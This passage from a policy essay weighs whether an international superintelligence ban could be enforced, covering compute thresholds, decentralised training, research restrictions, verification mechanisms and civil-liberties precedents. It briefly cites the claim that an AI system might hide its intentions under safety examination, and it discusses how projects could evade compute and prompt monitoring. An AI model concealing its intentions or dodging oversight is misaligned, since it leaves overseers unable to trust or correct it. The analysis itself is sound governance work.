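Some of Scher's trend lines rest on only two or three models, and their slopes range from about twofold a year to almost 30,000-fold. A critic commenting on the full post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, thought two inefficiently trained models had caused the high result. Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that point but still thought the method was unreliable and likely to overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. Even so, the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall in a year for one capability level.

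These studies measure different things, which explains part of the disagreement. The 2024 paper covers only the first, longest stage of training and stops in 2023. Scher's covers later years and includes the further training that turns a raw language model into a reasoning system. A developer who is catching up can also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That essay, which gives its author's view and not the organisation's, collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It attributes much of the remaining spread to poor data, because companies often don't publish how much compute they used. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

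### What the estimates would do to a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it reaches 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's treaty, after log(100)/log(r) years. A high-end gaming card doing 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Replacing 100 in the formula with about 30,000 therefore gives roughly how many years it would take for the requirement to fall within reach of a home computer running for a year.

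| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until one gaming card could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The last column probably gives dates that are too early, since a gaming card has too little memory to train a very large model. The starting point is also an assumption. If superintelligence needs 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, and that requirement falls threefold each year, it would take more than 12 years to reach 10^24.

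Once 10^24 FLOP was enough, 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, could perform that much computation in about two years. To preserve that two-year margin, the authority would have to shrink the permitted cluster as fast as the requirement fell. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the limit would drop from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, when inspectors would be registering single workstations.

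### Would progress continue at that speed under a ban?

All these estimates come from a period when developers had more compute every year. A ban would cut the size of training runs and much of the spending on AI research, and progress in methods may depend on both.

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett is a MIRI researcher who favours restraint, but his results suggest that compute limits alone would not stop progress. About half of the techniques would have been possible even if no researcher could use more than eight H100s. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model.

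The study counts only the experiments in published papers. It omits failed attempts and many of the later tests that show whether an idea still works in a large model, so its figures might understate the damage a limit would have done. New techniques have also been taking more compute to develop. If the trend Peter Barnett found continues, the median technique would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, and he thinks limits at that level might slow progress. But researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it.

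*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a ban would slow things down. The team trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed. The biggest change they tested was from the LSTM, which language researchers used until about 2017, to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a saving of several hundred times.

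If that is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as developers buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training text. For small training runs, they estimate that the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 was less than 100-fold, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

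However, their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the Epoch AI essay objects that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also checked whether gains had grown with scale and found the effect negligible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions whether it would still hold if compute stopped growing. Economists usually write capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so any improvement in A helps. An extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' result would be min(A, T) × T. In that formula, better algorithms do nothing once A exceeds T, so a government that capped T would soon cap capability as well. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs.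 Under a ban, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work on a few chips, and the historical record can't show how many they would find.

Better training data is another source of progress and may depend less on scale. The Epoch AI essay argues that cleaner and artificially generated text explains a large share of recent gains, and notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some improvements work with little compute, so even strict hardware controls would not halt progress.

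The catch-up figures of 16-fold and 60-fold are the least suitable for predicting what would happen under an effective ban. They describe how quickly the resources needed to match an existing system fall, often with that system's help. Nobody has built superintelligence, and if the ban held, there would be no superintelligent model to distil. The rates matter more for dangerous abilities that existing models have, or that a secret project achieves and others then copy.

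A ban would therefore probably slow the fall in required compute, though nobody knows by how much. If the ban slowed the fall from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold drop would take 11 years instead of four. That delay would help the case for a ban but would not remove the objection.

### Cheaper chips

Even if methods stopped improving, more people could afford a given amount of compute as prices fell. Peter Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. At that rate, computing power equal to the 16 H100s that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $36,000 in 2035. Since the treaty's limit is set in H100-equivalents, cheaper chips would bring many more dental practices, design studios and enthusiasts above it.

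Matthew Barnett argues that even if an international ban made chips 1,000 per cent more expensive, a decade of ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase. This assumes that chips would keep improving while governments suppressed the industry that makes them, which is doubtful because so few factories can produce advanced chips. But a ban that left the chip industry alone would not slow that progress. Replacing general-purpose chips with inference-only ones would weaken the link between cheaper hardware and cheaper training, as long as the restriction on the new chips held.

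### Training spread over many sites

The threshold for monitoring would also have to fall if developers could combine many small clusters. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one developer uses several data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own computers. Distributed training poses little difficulty for a ban when the sites are large, because inspectors who could find one site could find the others. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a possible 10-gigawatt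 run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build bigger single sites before they try it.

Decentralised training is more worrying because each participant may look like any other small user, and there is no single machine that a regulator could switch off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way across continents. The survey also quotes a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. According to the survey, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep scaling.

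Inspectors would still have the advantage at 10^26 FLOP. Even with no losses from slow connections, a run of that size would occupy about 200 clusters of 16 H100s for a year. The chips would cost around $100 million, and 200 owners would have to cooperate and keep quiet. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls remain useful, because participants still need chips. But evading inspectors becomes proportionally easier as compute requirements fall. After a tenfold fall, 20 clusters would be enough.

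*The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett's 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or leave detection to intelligence agencies. Because internet providers carry everyone's traffic, their search for hidden training would cover household internet traffic long before any household computer was dangerous by itself.

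### Models that are already public

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run them. The files for the best open models total about one terabyte and fit on a cheap external drive. Proving that someone has deleted a model is an unsolved problem, according to *The Closing Window*.

Even a strict ban would be limited because a frontier model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few chips in a single cluster. A compute threshold also counts only new training, so someone who modifies a public model benefits from its original training without that compute counting toward the threshold. The treaty's lower limit for modifying existing models, 10^23 FLOP, is meant to account for this. But sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so the rule would depend largely on small owners choosing to comply.

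The need to monitor ordinary computers depends on what publicly released models can do. *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing systems because it does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But its broad definition of danger includes models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. A ban could stop further releases, but if a developer had released such a model before the ban began, preventing its misuse would mean monitoring every cluster able to run it, and probably much equipment too small for any training rule to cover.

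### What advocates of a ban reply

Supporters of a ban often answer that governments should act while AI still depends on scarce chips. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign, argues that a ban today would be no more invasive for the average person than controls on nuclear technology. It concedes that serious AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. *The Closing Window* adds that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes, and recommends measures that governments could take before deciding on a ban, such as putting location trackers that owners cannot switch off in new AI chips and having small buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning it.

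The case for starting early is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ban would require home inspections from the start. It applies much less to the twentieth year of a ban, because an early start does not by itself stop the computing power needed to build superintelligence from falling. Governments would also have to act with less evidence of danger and more reason to hesitate.

The treaty therefore restricts research that would lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues regard this as regrettable but necessary, and *The Closing Window* says governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. This concedes that the objection is right about chip monitoring alone. Imperfect limits on research could still help. If they slowed progress to 1.1-fold a year, a hundredfold fall would take 48 years.

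Average rates of progress could mislead, because a single idea can bring as much progress as several typical years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need far fewer chips. People could also get around rules written for human researchers by using AI systems that can do the research themselves. This reply also shifts the intrusion from people's computers to what some of them study and publish.

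Other advocates treat a ban as a way to buy time. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a worldwide moratorium, acknowledged that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. They admit that this may not be practical, but say even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

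People who defend a ban on these grounds accept that the objection holds in the long run, but they don't think it rules out a ban. Governments could let the ban lapse, or replace it, once enforcing it would require searching homes. The value of the delay would depend on what researchers had learned by then about controlling superintelligence. If that problem takes 30 years to solve and compute limits work for only ten, the ban would end while the danger remained, and governments would face the choice critics predicted between mass surveillance and uncontrolled development.

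## Would researchers and their ideas have to be policed?

Chip limits alone would leave researchers free to improve algorithms and training data, often on clusters too small for MIRI's draft treaty to monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

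A hidden team would still be at a disadvantage. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small experiments but less well in large models, so the team would eventually want more chips than it could easily hide. Nobody outside the companies knows how soon, because the companies haven't published enough to show how much a shortage of compute slows their research.

### What the draft treaty would restrict

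The treaty covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to build;
- ways of training at scattered sites or otherwise getting round the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

Chip research is on the list because a new manufacturing method could produce chips that nobody tracks, and because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to conceal. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

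A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which would have to stop. Each member state would send a representative to the division, but the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

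Under the treaty, member states could not assist or share prohibited research, for example by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Each state would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to what is prohibited, penalise violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments explore whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity.

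They think this is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They added up the contributors developers listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff. The most important group may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

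Broader definitions give far larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier development.

A government could plausibly keep track of the 5,000 people who can improve today's methods inside a large company, but whoever invents a different method might not be among them. Scher and colleagues concede that an alternative approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers might never have worked for a leading developer, so no agency would have a reason to watch them.

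Most researchers would probably stop once the work was illegal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives what it calls a speculative estimate that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Applied to 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 researchers, which overlaps with estimates of how many researchers matter most today. They would have to work in hiding, with few chips and little chance to share results, so they would achieve much less than the same number of people at a company.

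Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A similar programme for a few thousand AI researchers would be expensive, given their salaries, but it would intrude on them much less than the threat of prison.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

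*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how governments could check compliance, but leaves open exactly which research they should prohibit. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups acting on their own. Scher sorts 28 verification mechanisms into four groups and ranks those within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including loss of privacy.

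| What the mechanisms target | Number | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of their code | Controlled workplaces |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data |

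Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, don't check anything and are there because they would make compliance more likely.

Encouraging whistleblowers is among the mildest measures. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped people reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing doesn't require anyone to read private messages. It is most useful against large projects, since every additional recruit is a potential informant, and least useful against two or three committed friends.

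Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no prohibited research was under way or planned. American executives already certify their companies' accounts similarly, with criminal penalties for false statements. This measure is cheap, but according to the paper, it would probably fail against a highly competent adversary.

Interviews put more pressure on individuals. Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials would question people who had worked on restricted topics or who now worked on something close to them. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The paper also considers adding lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable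 for screening. It argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but faulty results would then lead officials to investigate some innocent researchers.

Auditors could work full-time inside companies that might break the rules, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers there might have to register their plans and submit results for review before publication. An AI system could do much of the screening by reading code, experiment logs and research documents, and flagging only suspected violations for inspectors. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure the company screened everything and nobody had tricked the system.

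Monitoring software on researchers' work computers would record more of what they did. Many employers already use such software, but they don't usually let outside inspectors oversee it. If governments feared that staff would do prohibited work elsewhere, they could require staff to work in secure rooms without personal phones, and could check network activity and door records.

Looking for undeclared projects requires the most intrusive powers. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, trace payments for chip rentals and question people close to a researcher. Police could search properties and computers, perhaps with a warrant from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. They could also run sting operations, in which an undercover officer invites a researcher to join a fake secret project.

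Another method is to examine training runs instead of people. Inspectors would look for previously unknown AI methods in the code that developers submitted for monitored runs. A secret team could still make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but it could not use a large declared data centre to exploit it. This would not help against a state with a large hidden data centre, and the paper treats such sites as the hardest problem.

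In the paper's judgement, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects, and automated review of code and AI use would suit declared organisations best. It doesn't estimate how often any mechanism would catch a violation. Relying on intelligence agencies also leaves much of the privacy objection unanswered. The paper warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and it remains uncertain how easy the restrictions would be to verify.

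### The civil-liberties objection

Someone can accept every rule about chips and still object to governments deciding what people may study, teach and publish. US courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before publication, are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that classifying AI research as secret would lead to such restraints. Their conclusion carries some weight because both support restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher helped write the treaty.

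To block a paper, the government would have to show that publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way the United States had demonstrated the atomic bomb's. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence, but it fell far short of the damage the test describes. A court would also ask what harm the particular paper would cause, and most research papers contribute only a small step.

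Licensing the release of finished models would be easier to defend. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the rules are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher also think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The treaty is therefore most open to legal challenge when it restricts algorithms, the part of AI that its chip rules can't control.

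American rulemaking could also be too slow for the treaty. Mark and Scher say that no federal agency has the authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it. A major new rule can then take up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. The treaty's technical body could change the boundary of prohibited research overnight. Congress could exempt the agency from the usual steps, but researchers would then have less warning before their work became a crime.

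The line between permitted and banned research is hard to draw. Research on a medical model would be legal, but a cheaper way of training it might work equally well for a general-purpose model. Safety research is also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as safety work and became a standard way to make commercial chatbots useful. A reviewer could reasonably have classed the original proposal as permitted or banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult, even though its system of registering plans in advance depends on such predictions.

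If penalties were severe and the line between legal and banned research were unclear, many researchers would avoid legal topics near that line. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If fear of prosecution drove people out of that field, the ban might have to last longer.

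The treaty would also allow officials to monitor the employment of people who had broken no law but had worked on restricted topics. Changing careers would not necessarily end the monitoring. Government scientists with security clearances accept comparable intrusion, but they agreed to it when they took the job, whereas AI researchers could be monitored because of a subject they had studied openly.

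Scher and colleagues reply that they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They expect the restrictions to do little harm outside AI, but admit that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it. They also point out that governments already restrict some dangerous knowledge.

### What happened when governments restricted knowledge

The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Offenders faced fines and prison, but officials often relied on pressure. In 1950 they persuaded *Scientific American* to change an article on the hydrogen bomb and burn 3,000 printed copies. Prosecutions remain rare, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets. The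 rule is still in force, although the government has gradually released some of the information.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but no group outside government has been widely reported to have obtained one. It is hard to know how much of this is due to secrecy, because a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which few people can get. A better test of secrecy alone comes from 1940, when physicists in America withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the result may have slowed the German programme considerably, but only because the Germans made their own mistake.

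The government tried to enforce the born-secret rule in *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, had worked out the design over six months from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

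The order lasted about six months. While it was in force, a researcher found a detailed government report on bomb design that officials had released by mistake to the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, describing what he had deduced on his own. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

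The government's lawsuit also helped confirm that Morland was broadly right, as scientists at a federal laboratory complained at the time. Suppressing an AI paper could likewise confirm that its ideas were right. The consequences might be worse, because Morland's readers still had no plutonium, whereas people who read about a training algorithm could run it on rented chips. Advocates of a ban can answer that a six-month delay is useful when AI is advancing quickly. But they would need to win such delays repeatedly, often after researchers had already posted the papers online.

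In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written as an academic project. In 1996 a federal court agreed that his source code, the version people read and write, was protected speech. An appeals panel upheld his challenge in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, the version machines run. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the court could rule. The lawsuit ended in 2003 without a binding precedent, and strong encryption is now standard in phones and web browsers.

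The encryption controls failed partly because businesses everywhere wanted encryption and anyone could copy it. Both are true of better AI training methods. Courts have since upheld several restrictions on software because of what it does when run, so the Bernstein case does not establish that AI code would always be exempt from regulation.

Limits on human cloning have lasted better. In 2001 the British Parliament made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and later fertility law kept the prohibition. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The US Congress has never passed a general ban, but it denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born.

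Cloning research continued anyway. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, which was legal as long as they used no federal funds. The British law could allow such research because it bans a clear final step, which requires a pregnancy and brings little profit. With superintelligence, nobody knows which training run would be the final step, and companies expect to make a great deal of money from the steps before it. The treaty therefore tries to stop research much earlier, and cloning is a less encouraging precedent for it than it first appears.

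### When AI systems do the research

The plan to watch a few thousand experts assumes that people do the research, but figures from Anthropic suggest that this is changing. The company says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, with humans supervising. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

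OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is also self-reported, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

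AI research still needs human judgement, but fewer people may be able to do more of it. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a secret project will need only computing power and a copy of a capable model. It won't have to recruit experts, who might refuse or report it. Interviews and whistleblowing, the mildest ways to police research, would then catch fewer projects.

Such a project could need little hardware. The largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored has 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, just enough to hold one of the best open models. A single copy would work slowly and still need chips for its experiments. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects copies of an AI that does research to be much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if smaller models that run on consumer hardware become good enough.

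Governments could respond by scanning requests to existing models for signs of prohibited research. AI companies already scan for other dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons. According to the paper, adding AI research to these scans would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scans covered everything would be much harder. Users might disguise their requests, and a model running on an unmonitored cluster would not be scanned.

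Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. That is true of an AI agent working alone inside a company. But people write the prompts sent to a public chatbot, and they include their medical worries, business plans and political opinions. Even if a classifier looking for prohibited AI work wrongly flagged only one prompt in 10,000, a service that handled a billion prompts a day would get 100,000 false alarms a day. Ordinary programmers would set off many of them, because legal machine-learning code often looks much like the prohibited kind.

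Inspectors wouldn't need to read prompts if chips ran only approved models that couldn't do AI research. The paper suggests that developers of new models might have to limit computer code to 5 per cent of the training data and show that each model scored below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Limiting code would make the models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses. The tests would give only limited assurance, since researchers can't yet prove that a model lacks a skill. The chip restrictions might also be bypassed, since similar controls on copyrighted films and music have a poor record of preventing unauthorised use.

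How much of this a ban would need depends on when it started. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to control training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that monitoring the use of models would become harder as the models improved, and might become impossible. If the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are even roughly right, a ban that started now would need some of that monitoring, at least inside the companies with the most capable models.

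## Would enforcement concentrate power dangerously?

A ban might need inspectors, interviewers and automated scans, all under some authority's control. Some critics think this authority would end up watching everyone, because stopping a technology that anyone can use takes near-total policing. Others expect a world government, a single licensed builder of superintelligence, or emergency powers that officials never give back. These fears rest on different assumptions, so a ban could avoid one outcome and still lead to another.

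### Policing a technology that anyone could use

The collar of cameras and microphones comes from Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will probably draw one and be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, nor can they reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

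Bostrom's clearest example is "easy nukes", an imagined world where anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million tried to use such a bomb each year, there would be 8,000 attempts in a world of eight billion people. To keep the yearly chance of even one success at 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Investigating crimes afterwards couldn't achieve that, so governments would have to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom argues that in some circumstances nothing less would work, but he doesn't recommend building such a system now, and he warns that it could itself produce a lasting tyranny.

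Superintelligence doesn't fit this example as long as it needs tens of thousands of rare chips, because only a small number of companies and governments could attempt it. If two of them tried secretly each year, inspectors would have to catch 199 of every 200 attempts to keep the yearly chance of a success at 1 per cent. That is a demanding standard, but the inspectors would be watching large organisations instead of billions of people.

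Bostrom's paper also describes dangers that better match the present race. Powerful actors may have strong incentives to do something destructive, or a technology may have a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late. When states have such incentives, his remedy is stronger global governance, meaning some way of making countries cooperate, which doesn't require watching individuals. His analysis therefore supports an international authority over frontier AI today. It would support mass surveillance only if ordinary people could obtain the compute needed to build such AI.

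*Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, an online essay, argues that the more governments let the technology spread early on, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. Scher and colleagues also expect a late halt to require more invasive measures, because governments would have to control inference as well as training. Some people would still rather wait until AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* and credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with a concise case for pausing as soon as possible.

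### Does a long ban need a world authority?

The second part of Matthew Barnett's police-state argument concerns relations between countries. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argues that sustaining a pause for long enough would probably require a world government. Any country outside the agreement could develop advanced AI and might, within a decade, become richer than the rest of the world combined. If some countries refused to join, creating a world government might mean going to war with them.

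Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, yet havens survive because each one profits from being a haven. He expects the profits from AI to be much larger. Since October 2021, more than 130 countries have backed a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinational companies without a world government. But the United States later obtained an exemption for its own multinationals, which also supports Barnett's doubts about powerful countries.

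Unlike a tax haven, however, a country that built a superintelligence it couldn't control would harm its own people as well as others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, analyzes how this affects countries' incentives.

In his example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival doesn't faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent. If its rival is racing, a country lowers the risk by racing too, and might also get to shape the world that follows. If its rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, so each country has good reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag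 hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Two governments that believed those numbers would need a way to check on each other, but not a world government. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would race anyway, as Carlsmith accepts, and others could stop it only through pressure or force. How much central power a ban needs therefore depends heavily on how many governments believe the danger is real.

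Barnett also doubts that a pause would end on schedule. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended legal limits on advanced AI that delayed its spread by more than ten years. Governments could legislate an indefinite pause, extend one that was meant to be short, or set safety rules that nobody could meet. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that turned into a complete exit from nuclear power. In the United States, building a reactor remained legal, but nuclear capacity had been roughly flat since 1990. Barnett expects AI to stall in the same way if developers have to prove that a system is safe, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

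Two other moratoria ended after scientists or officials agreed how to review the research. Biologists voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding certain research that makes viruses more dangerous. A ban has a realistic way to end if it sets a rule that developers can satisfy, but it may not if it demands proof.

Barnett thinks the damage from a police state could outlast the pause itself. He points to eastern Germany, where decades of communist rule still influence how people vote. That dictatorship controlled nearly every part of life, so the example has little bearing on a treaty that inspects data centres. It is more relevant to a ban that lasts long enough to require monitoring homes. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing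 that.

Carlsmith and Barnett disagree less about the dangers of enforcement than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building world-ending AI. He is much less hopeful about keeping that confidence for decades. Being highly confident that no rival government had a hidden team improving algorithms would require a surveillance system that, he writes, "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". So his case for restraint mostly supports a halt of years, while Barnett's warning is strongest against a halt of several decades.

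### Who would be allowed to build?

Dean Ball's worry would remain even if every country joined willingly. He set it out in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

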